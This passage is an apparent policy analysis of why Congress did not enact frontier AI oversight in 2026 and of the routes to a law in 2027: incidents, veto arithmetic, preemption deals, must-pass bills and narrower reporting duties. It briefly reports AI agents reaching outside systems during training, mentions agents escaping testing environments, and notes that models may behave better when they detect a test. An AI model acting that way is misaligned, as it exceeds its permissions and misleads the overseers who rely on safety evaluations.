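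Trump's response made a Republican bill harder to pass. On 14 September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

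Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their Risk Evaluation Act. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

Senate Republican leaders were less dismissive but did not promise a vote either. Thune called the bill he was negotiating the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, cited other priorities and a lack of time. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

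John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September for a smaller bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He said that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the senators did not yet have bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait until after the election. He said the delay frustrated him. No committee vote on the bill had been reported by early December.

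The negotiators have not said publicly which clause divided them. Government testing and preemption probably both contributed to the split, because each affected what Democrats would accept in exchange for giving up state laws. Cantwell was not in the talks, but she opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption with a weak federal standard.

### The blocked bill and the voluntary accord

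*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One, from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would get early access to new models and set enforceable technical standards for frontier developers. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September.

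Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market flotations in history would voluntarily regulate themselves when they could maximise their share price instead. Cruz objected, and that was enough to stop the bill. He gave several reasons:

- It would put too much authority in the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".
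- It did not deal with the patchwork of state laws.
- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".
- The United States is in an economic and ideological race with China.

The complaint about haste has some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have passed it without a hearing, a markup or any amendments. But Cruz chairs the committee that could have held the hearing and markup. His concern about concentrated power is also reasonable, and senators could have addressed it by amending the bill to let developers appeal to a court. The draft he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar already included such an appeal.

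That same day, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. He and several of the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to internal safety controls, independent external audits and reviews by their boards, according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

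The accord's audits resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but no official has the legal power to punish a company for ignoring the accord. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Tillis wanted roughly that sequence, in which the industry would devise its own rules and some kind of certification, and Congress could then write some of them into law.

The accord did not cause the standstill in the Senate talks, which Everett and Gold had reported that morning, hours before the lunch. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had been discussing voluntary standards with companies since July, so the prospect of an accord may have discouraged senators beforehand. The accord certainly gave Republican leaders an alternative to legislation. Johnson left the meeting praising the industry's "statement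 of principles" and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating.

In October 2026 the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said it would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That deadline falls around the start of February 2027, about a month after the current Congress ends. Republicans who want to wait for the assessment therefore have a reason not to pass anything in 2026.

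### Would oversight slow American developers?

Johnson mainly argued that heavy regulation would let China overtake the United States. A rule that stopped training for a year could have that effect, and a broad pause like the one Senator Bernie Sanders proposed carries the greatest risk. Even a modest rule takes engineers away from other work, and officials can interpret it more strictly than Congress intended.

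Most of the bills would cause much less delay. If a government board reviewed a model for 45 days before release, the developer could keep training the next one. Each release would be postponed by up to 45 days, but the delays would not accumulate. The delay could be shorter if the board tested the model while the company did its own final checks.

Poor safety can also delay developers. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents reached outside systems, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed internal safety standards. Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. If he is right, the country could accept some delay for testing without losing its lead. If the lead is small, the objection to delay is stronger, but so is the case for protecting the models from theft,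 which several of the bills would require.

### Would it protect the largest companies?

Fixed compliance costs are easier for rich companies to bear, so established developers may welcome rules that keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get such rules. Trump raised a different suspicion in September 2026, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

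The bills' thresholds deal with much of this problem. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three audits would add at most 1.5% to that spending. The bill's definition might also cover universities and start-ups that modify very large open-source models, and the objection is stronger for them.

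Exempting small companies also leaves gaps in oversight, because small developers can produce dangerous models too as training becomes cheaper. Legislators who want to avoid protecting large companies therefore have to accept some of these gaps or use public money to pay for smaller developers' tests.

### Are the tests good enough?

A law that depends on safety tests could give false assurance if the tests are poor. Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 test runs without doing anything dangerous. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour is p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is:

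(1 − p)^1000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.003, so the clean result is still compatible with a dangerous act in roughly one run in 330. At a million runs a day, that would be about 3,000 dangerous acts. The calculation also makes two unsafe assumptions, that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better because it has detected a test.

Tests are more useful for finding danger than for proving safety, because a single run in which an agent breaks into another company's computers is a good reason to delay its release, while a thousand clean runs prove little. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that imperfect tests can still change what a developer does.

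The weakness of the tests is therefore a better argument against certifying AI systems as safe than against requiring companies to test them. The Risk Evaluation Act would require only testing, and the results could help officials design better tests. The voluntary accord relies on outside auditors, who would have to use many of the same methods, so its supporters cannot consistently reject a law just because the tests are immature.

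### Is existing law enough?

Trump said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, citing the Justice Department and the FBI. Officials have used some of that power. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents as part of a consumer-protection investigation. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

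In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to some of its most advanced models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It lifted the controls around the end of that month. Foreigners can usually use a public model, so a strict export control can end Americans' access to it too. Also in June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review.

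These examples weaken the claim that the government is powerless, but they do not show that existing law is adequate. Consumer-protection and criminal cases are mostly brought after harm has occurred, and the FTC must usually show that a company deceived or unfairly injured consumers, a standard poorly suited to weapons risks. Export controls can apply sooner, but Congress did not write them to judge whether a model is safe. Hawley made a milder version of this argument. He was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally, and wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

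In the June episode, the president's administration was willing to restrict a model by executive action while opposing laws that would require it to follow a set procedure. A desire to preserve its own discretion explains this better than a dislike of government intervention.

### How AI developers lobbied

In 2025 much of the industry lobbied for preemption, meaning federal rules that would displace state ones. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Amazon complained of a growing patchwork of state laws but did not explicitly request preemption, and that Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their submissions. American Edge, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

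Political committees then raised far larger sums. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two committees wanted different things from Congress, so not all of this money went toward opposing regulation.

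By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk were publicly calling for caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were playing down the danger of runaway AI. Anthropic's reported objections to the Senate draft suggest that some developers that wanted federal rules wanted a particular kind. A company can delay a bill by arguing over its terms even if it sincerely supports regulation.

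Lobbying had little visible success in either direction. The moratorium failed despite the industry's campaign for it, and Congress did not act when several leading executives asked for oversight. The political committees may have had more influence than is visible, because members who fear expensive advertisements in the next election may quietly avoid a bill. This explanation is plausible but hard to test because such decisions leave no public record.

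### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Resistance from Trump and senior Republicans is the best-supported explanation for the failures of 2026. Johnson said he would not act, Cruz blocked Warner's bill in person, and the White House had opposed even Utah's modest requirements. All three could stop or delay a bill and explained their positions publicly.

Presidential opposition cannot explain the whole period. After his 2023 executive order, President Biden's administration called on Congress to develop AI policies, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), but Congress passed no oversight law. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, Cruz and a few other Republicans kept bipartisan AI bills out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios (2024). One was the AI Safety Institute bill, which had industry support and had been approved by the Senate Commerce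 Committee. Cruz considered the bills an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach.

Nearly as much evidence points to the dispute over preemption. It appears in Cruz's stated reasons for blocking Warner's bill, in Cantwell's conditions and in Trahan's revisions. It also explains why members who agreed on federal duties could not agree on a bill. But it mattered less in 2023 and 2024, when few states had passed laws on frontier models, so it cannot explain why the early licensing proposals failed.

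The election calendar explains less. It kept the House away for six weeks and gave leaders an excuse to wait, but the talks did not produce a bill in the month after the election either. Lobbying ranks lower still, because little direct evidence shows that it decided any particular outcome. Practical objections, especially concern about competition with China, clearly influenced what Republicans would accept, but they do not by themselves explain why Congress failed to pass even the mildest measures, such as incident reporting.

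The White House helped with the texts of two export bills, OVERWATCH and MATCH, though Trump endorsed neither. There is no comparable report of it helping to draft duties for frontier developers. Both kinds of bill would reduce the president's discretion, but he could sign OVERWATCH without contradicting his public position on chips. To sign an oversight bill, he would have to accept that a danger he had called a hoax was serious enough to regulate.

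The export sponsors also had bill text for the White House to edit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved both export bills by the end of April, but the senators negotiating the main oversight bill had still not published a text.

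## What would lead Congress to enact domestic oversight?

From January 2027, Democrats will be able to pass an oversight bill in the House without Republican votes and will need only four Republicans to end debate on it in the Senate. The bill would also need President Trump's consent, unless 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members voted to override his veto.

Trump has said he does not want new AI rules. But on 3 December 2026 he signed an energy law that makes data centres pay for the power supplies they need, so he will accept some duties on the AI industry as part of a bill he likes. A serious incident, a deal on state laws, a must-pass bill or a narrower proposal could each make him more likely to consent.

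### The votes

Democrats have won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 45 and their best result since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the independents who caucus with them.

| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
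| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

*Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reported that three House races were still open on 2 December, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 Republican votes to override a veto in the House. The Senate would be harder, because they would need 11 Republicans there, a quarter of the party's senators.

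These figures assume full attendance and a united Democratic party. Absences would lower the number of votes needed to override a veto, but not the number needed to end debate in the Senate. Each Democrat who voted no would have to be replaced by one more Republican voting yes.

Political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the members at these margins, more than the average member, decide what can become law. For an AI bill, the first such member is the fourth most willing Republican senator. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Ted Cruz and John Thune have each sponsored or negotiated a safety bill. Their votes would be enough if all four backed the same bill, but so far they have backed different proposals.

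To override a veto, seven more Republican senators would have to vote against a president of their own party. Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular (non-pocket) vetoes since 1789.

### A serious incident

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of how a disaster can lead to a law. Congress tends to act when attention to a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. A disaster draws attention to the problem, usually for a short time, so it is most likely to lead to a law when sponsors already have a bill.

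In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Reformers had been promoting a drug bill since 1933, and Congress passed it in June 1938 with a new requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) trace that requirement to the poisonings. A company could sell its drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. The Romney bill of 2024 would similarly have let a developer go ahead if officials took no action.

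Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. He found that such events generally move a subject up the congressional agenda, but that the effect varies between fields and depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to press for change. Oil spills are his closest case to AI. Congress had argued over a spill-liability law for more than a decade, largely about whether it should override state laws, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Within 17 months, Congress passed a law that let states keep stricter rules.

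Disasters do not always lead to broad laws, so looking only at those that did overstates the effect of incidents. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made it free for consumers to freeze their credit files but passed no general law on data security, and whether a federal law should preempt state laws was again one of the disputes.

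AI has had incidents but no comparable disaster. The Hugging Face breach and the warnings of September 2026 led to bills and negotiations but no law. The Senate blocked even the AI Emergency Button Act, Kennedy's bill on shutdown systems. Nobody died in the breach, and few members of the public would have noticed it.

A larger AI failure might not have an obvious cause. In November, disruptions affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said investigators had ruled out a cyberattack, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. It was clear whose tanker had spilled the oil in the 1989 Exxon Valdez disaster, but if an AI agent disrupted a bank, investigators might need months to establish that the agent was responsible, and its developer might hold the best evidence.

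The administration could also respond to an incident without Congress, as it did in June when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. That would reduce the pressure on Congress to act. An incident is still the most likely route to a comprehensive law, and the National Law Review expects that Congress will not pass one otherwise.

### The president's consent

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took his September remarks about existing powers as a sign that he would not sign new rules. His tone changed after the election, at least on energy. "I think we're going to have a lot of bipartisan victories," he said when he signed the energy law.

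Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed some of the strictest AI bills, thinks Trump may be persuadable on safety. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders said in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). The September statements may therefore not be final, but Trump could also change his mind after promising to sign a bill.

Divided government does not by itself prevent major laws. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) counted important laws from 1946 to 1990 and found that Congress passed them at about the same rate whether or not one party controlled both Congress and the White House. But presidents wanted or could tolerate many of those laws.

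A reluctant president has accepted regulation before, in company auditing. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed, President George W. Bush favoured modest changes, and the Republican House passed a fairly weak bill. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. Three weeks later the Democratic-controlled Senate passed a stronger bill 97–0. On 30 July Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect and discipline auditors.

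The case shows how quickly a president can move, but it occurred when voters were losing savings and the midterm elections were less than four months away. In 2027 the next federal elections will be more than a year off, and Trump will not be a candidate in them. Republican members of Congress who face voters in 2028 have more reason to worry, so pressure on Trump is likely to come through them.

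Haste can also produce poor law. Roberta Romano, a professor of corporate law, argued in 2005 that the available research did not support several rules Congress had put into Sarbanes–Oxley. Congress could reduce that risk for AI by holding hearings and marking up a bill before the next crisis.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal approval of pipelines, power lines and other large projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators wrote it and released the text on 30 September. The Senate passed it 62–33 in November, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December. House Democrats voted 165–46 against the bill, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, supported it, while the party's House leaders opposed it.

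The act also puts duties on the industry that trains and runs AI models. Utilities may not charge their other customers for the extra cost of supplying a new data centre, and they must obtain money or guarantees from the data centre's owner before building the necessary equipment (Sheppard, *BAAJA Permitting Reform*, 2026). An owner that leaves early must keep paying.

Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) says the September text applied the main cost rule to data centres drawing 20 megawatts or more. If each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, those chips would take roughly 200 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule would therefore cover almost any new site where a company might train a frontier model, but it regulates the electricity supply, not the model.

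Like the frontier bills, the act had sponsors from both parties, imposes costs on large technology companies, and offers those companies something in return. Data-centre owners will pay for grid upgrades but get permits faster. The environmental group NRDC complained in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that the bill contained many of the industry's requests, including permission to displace up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the previous limit.

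Frontier AI oversight has no coalition comparable to the one behind the energy permitting act, which united business groups, fossil-fuel and renewable-energy companies and many unions (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). The White House also helped broker the deal (Hindustan Times, *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*). Large AI companies avoided public statements on the act, so its sponsors faced no open opposition from them (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026).

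The cost rule is also much easier to administer than a safety rule. Utilities already measure how much power a data centre uses, and a federal commission regulates electricity prices. An agency testing models for catastrophic risks would have to develop many of its methods.

Trump's support was essential. If he had vetoed the act and every member had voted the same way, the override would have failed by two votes in the Senate and 35 in the House. He did not mention data centres in his remarks at the signing, according to AP. This suggests he might accept an AI safety duty as a small part of a bill he wanted for other reasons, though he could accept a duty on electricity costs without agreeing that AI models are dangerous.

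Democrats disagreed over whether they could have got a better permitting reform bill by waiting for another president. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) describes some members who thought no better deal was possible with a Republican in the White House and others who thought the concessions were too great. Democrats would face the same choice between accepting a bill and waiting if Trump offered to sign a weak AI oversight bill.

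### A settlement on state laws

Preemption of state laws is the main benefit that Congress could offer AI developers. In 2016, the chemical industry accepted stronger federal regulation in exchange for preemption. States including California and Maine had started to restrict chemicals because federal regulators rarely did, and manufacturers wanted one national standard. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency more power to test and restrict chemicals. Once the agency has ruled on a chemical, states generally cannot impose new restrictions to address the risks it considered, though they kept restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016. A Republican Congress passed the law, with a 403–12 vote in the House, and a Democratic president signed it.

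An AI bill could similarly leave the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois in force, and block new state duties on catastrophic risk only after a federal agency had issued its own rules. Companies would know which rules applied to them, and states could still act if the agency did nothing. The Senate's September draft was already a step towards a limited override. Reuters reported that it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" from AI models.

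The election has made a bargain harder to reach. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. More states can now pass strict AI laws, which gives developers more reason to want preemption and Democrats less reason to grant it. The National Law Review expects Democrats in Congress to treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

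Trump has just signed a permitting act whose September text set a federal minimum for what data centres must pay and let states charge them more or treat them less favourably than other industries. He may not see this as a precedent for AI regulation, because states have long regulated retail electricity. But it weakens the argument that an AI company cannot operate under a federal minimum with stricter rules in some states.

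### A must-pass bill

Attaching an oversight provision to a must-pass bill gets it a floor vote and makes it harder to veto. Congress strengthened aviation oversight this way during Trump's first term. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gave the Federal Aviation Administration more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The House had passed a version by voice vote, but the final text became law as part of a large package of government funding and pandemic relief. Trump called the package a disgrace because of its spending but signed it on 27 December 2020.

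The final defence bill of 2025 passed both chambers with more than two thirds of the vote. A provision in such a bill can therefore pass with a veto-proof majority even if few members care about AI. The three export bills have used this route. From January, Democrats will control the committees that draft and clear provisions.

Opponents kept preemption and GAIN AI out of the 2025 defence bill in private talks. Republicans could block an oversight provision the same way by threatening to vote against the bill that contains it. Trump vetoed a defence bill in 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies, so he might be willing to veto another over technology policy. Being part of a must-pass bill helps a provision more if the president mildly dislikes it than if he strongly opposes it.

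### A narrower bill

Sponsors could limit their bills to requiring incident reports or audits. The best precedent is the law on reporting cyberattacks. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Congress considered making operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks, but negotiators left the requirement out of that year's defence bill. Congress enacted it three months later in a funding bill. Companies covered by the law will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.

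The law also shows how slowly such a duty can take effect. It does not bind companies until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a final rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. An AI bill could avoid this delay by putting the essential terms in the statute, as California did.

Many of the elements needed for Congress to act on AI exist. The largest developers already have to report some incidents to California. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting. Bill Gates dismissed the debate over kill switches and favours compulsory monitoring instead.

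A bill on audits could build on September's White House accord, in which companies promised external audits. Its sponsors could present it as Trump's own policy, as the sponsors of OVERWATCH did with his position on Blackwell chips.

Even modest proposals have failed, including Utah's bill on safety plans and incident reports and Kennedy's bill on company-controlled shutdowns. Some Democrats may also refuse a narrow bill for fear that Congress would then consider the subject closed. Their concern is reasonable, since reporting an incident does not prevent another. Still, regular reports would give Congress better evidence for a stronger law and make it easier to determine whether AI caused a future disaster.

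### What do voters want?

In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because that figure combines AI with data centres, it is weak evidence that voters support testing frontier models. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Those votes are better evidence of strong feeling than a poll, but they concern only data centres.

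Other surveys asked about AI policy more directly. The National Law Review cites an October poll in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but does not name the pollster or give the question. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for regulation, says 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. This figure deserves little weight because few people would say they oppose safety.

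In a 2025 Gallup poll that asked adults to choose between AI rules and faster development, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

Broad public support often fails to produce a law. Polls have shown for years that more than 80% of Americans favour background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them. Public opinion gives members who already want an AI law some political protection, but it will change Republicans' votes only if they think they could lose their seats over the issue.

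### Plans for 2027

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published the most important plan. Her framework of 7 October would have NIST write enforceable standards on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from testing environments. A covered model could be released only after an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

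MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says developers would also have to give qualified testers access and report dangerous failures. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* adds that Cantwell wants legal liability for foreseeable harm, whistleblower protections and a crisis hotline with China.

The audit requirement goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers release models without prior approval. If auditors could keep a model off the market by refusing to confirm that it met the standards, the requirement would work much like a licence. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the role for NIST because NIST's standards are usually voluntary, but it seems to underestimate the plan, since Cantwell would make these standards enforceable. The paper more convincingly criticizes the framework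 for not saying what would happen to state laws, the question Cruz and other Republicans care about most.

Other members have different priorities:

- Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. It would leave state laws in place.
- Sanders plans several bills and still wants to ban superintelligence.
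- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.
- Mark Warner wants NIST to lead the testing of AI models.
- Ted Lieu will continue to promote the AI Kill Switch Act.

Schumer's spokeswoman said Senate Democrats would make AI a top priority and were working on comprehensive legislation, according to WFTV. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. In the House, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran lead a new caucus that plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

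These are intentions, and AI bills will compete with other legislation for time in Congress. Democrats also plan to spend their first 100 days on the cost of living, including votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health-insurance tax credits. They do not yet agree whether AI companies should face licences, lawsuits, new taxes or a federal charter like a bank's.

Investigations are much more certain than new laws, because committee chairs can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without Trump's signature. The National Law Review expects investigations to begin in early 2027, but says many AI bills may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. It gives the best odds to bills on children's online safety and chip exports, rather than frontier models. A reporting or audit requirement for frontier models could still pass before then if Cantwell and Cruz agreed on how it would affect state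 laws. It would probably have the best chance as part of the next defence bill, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027.
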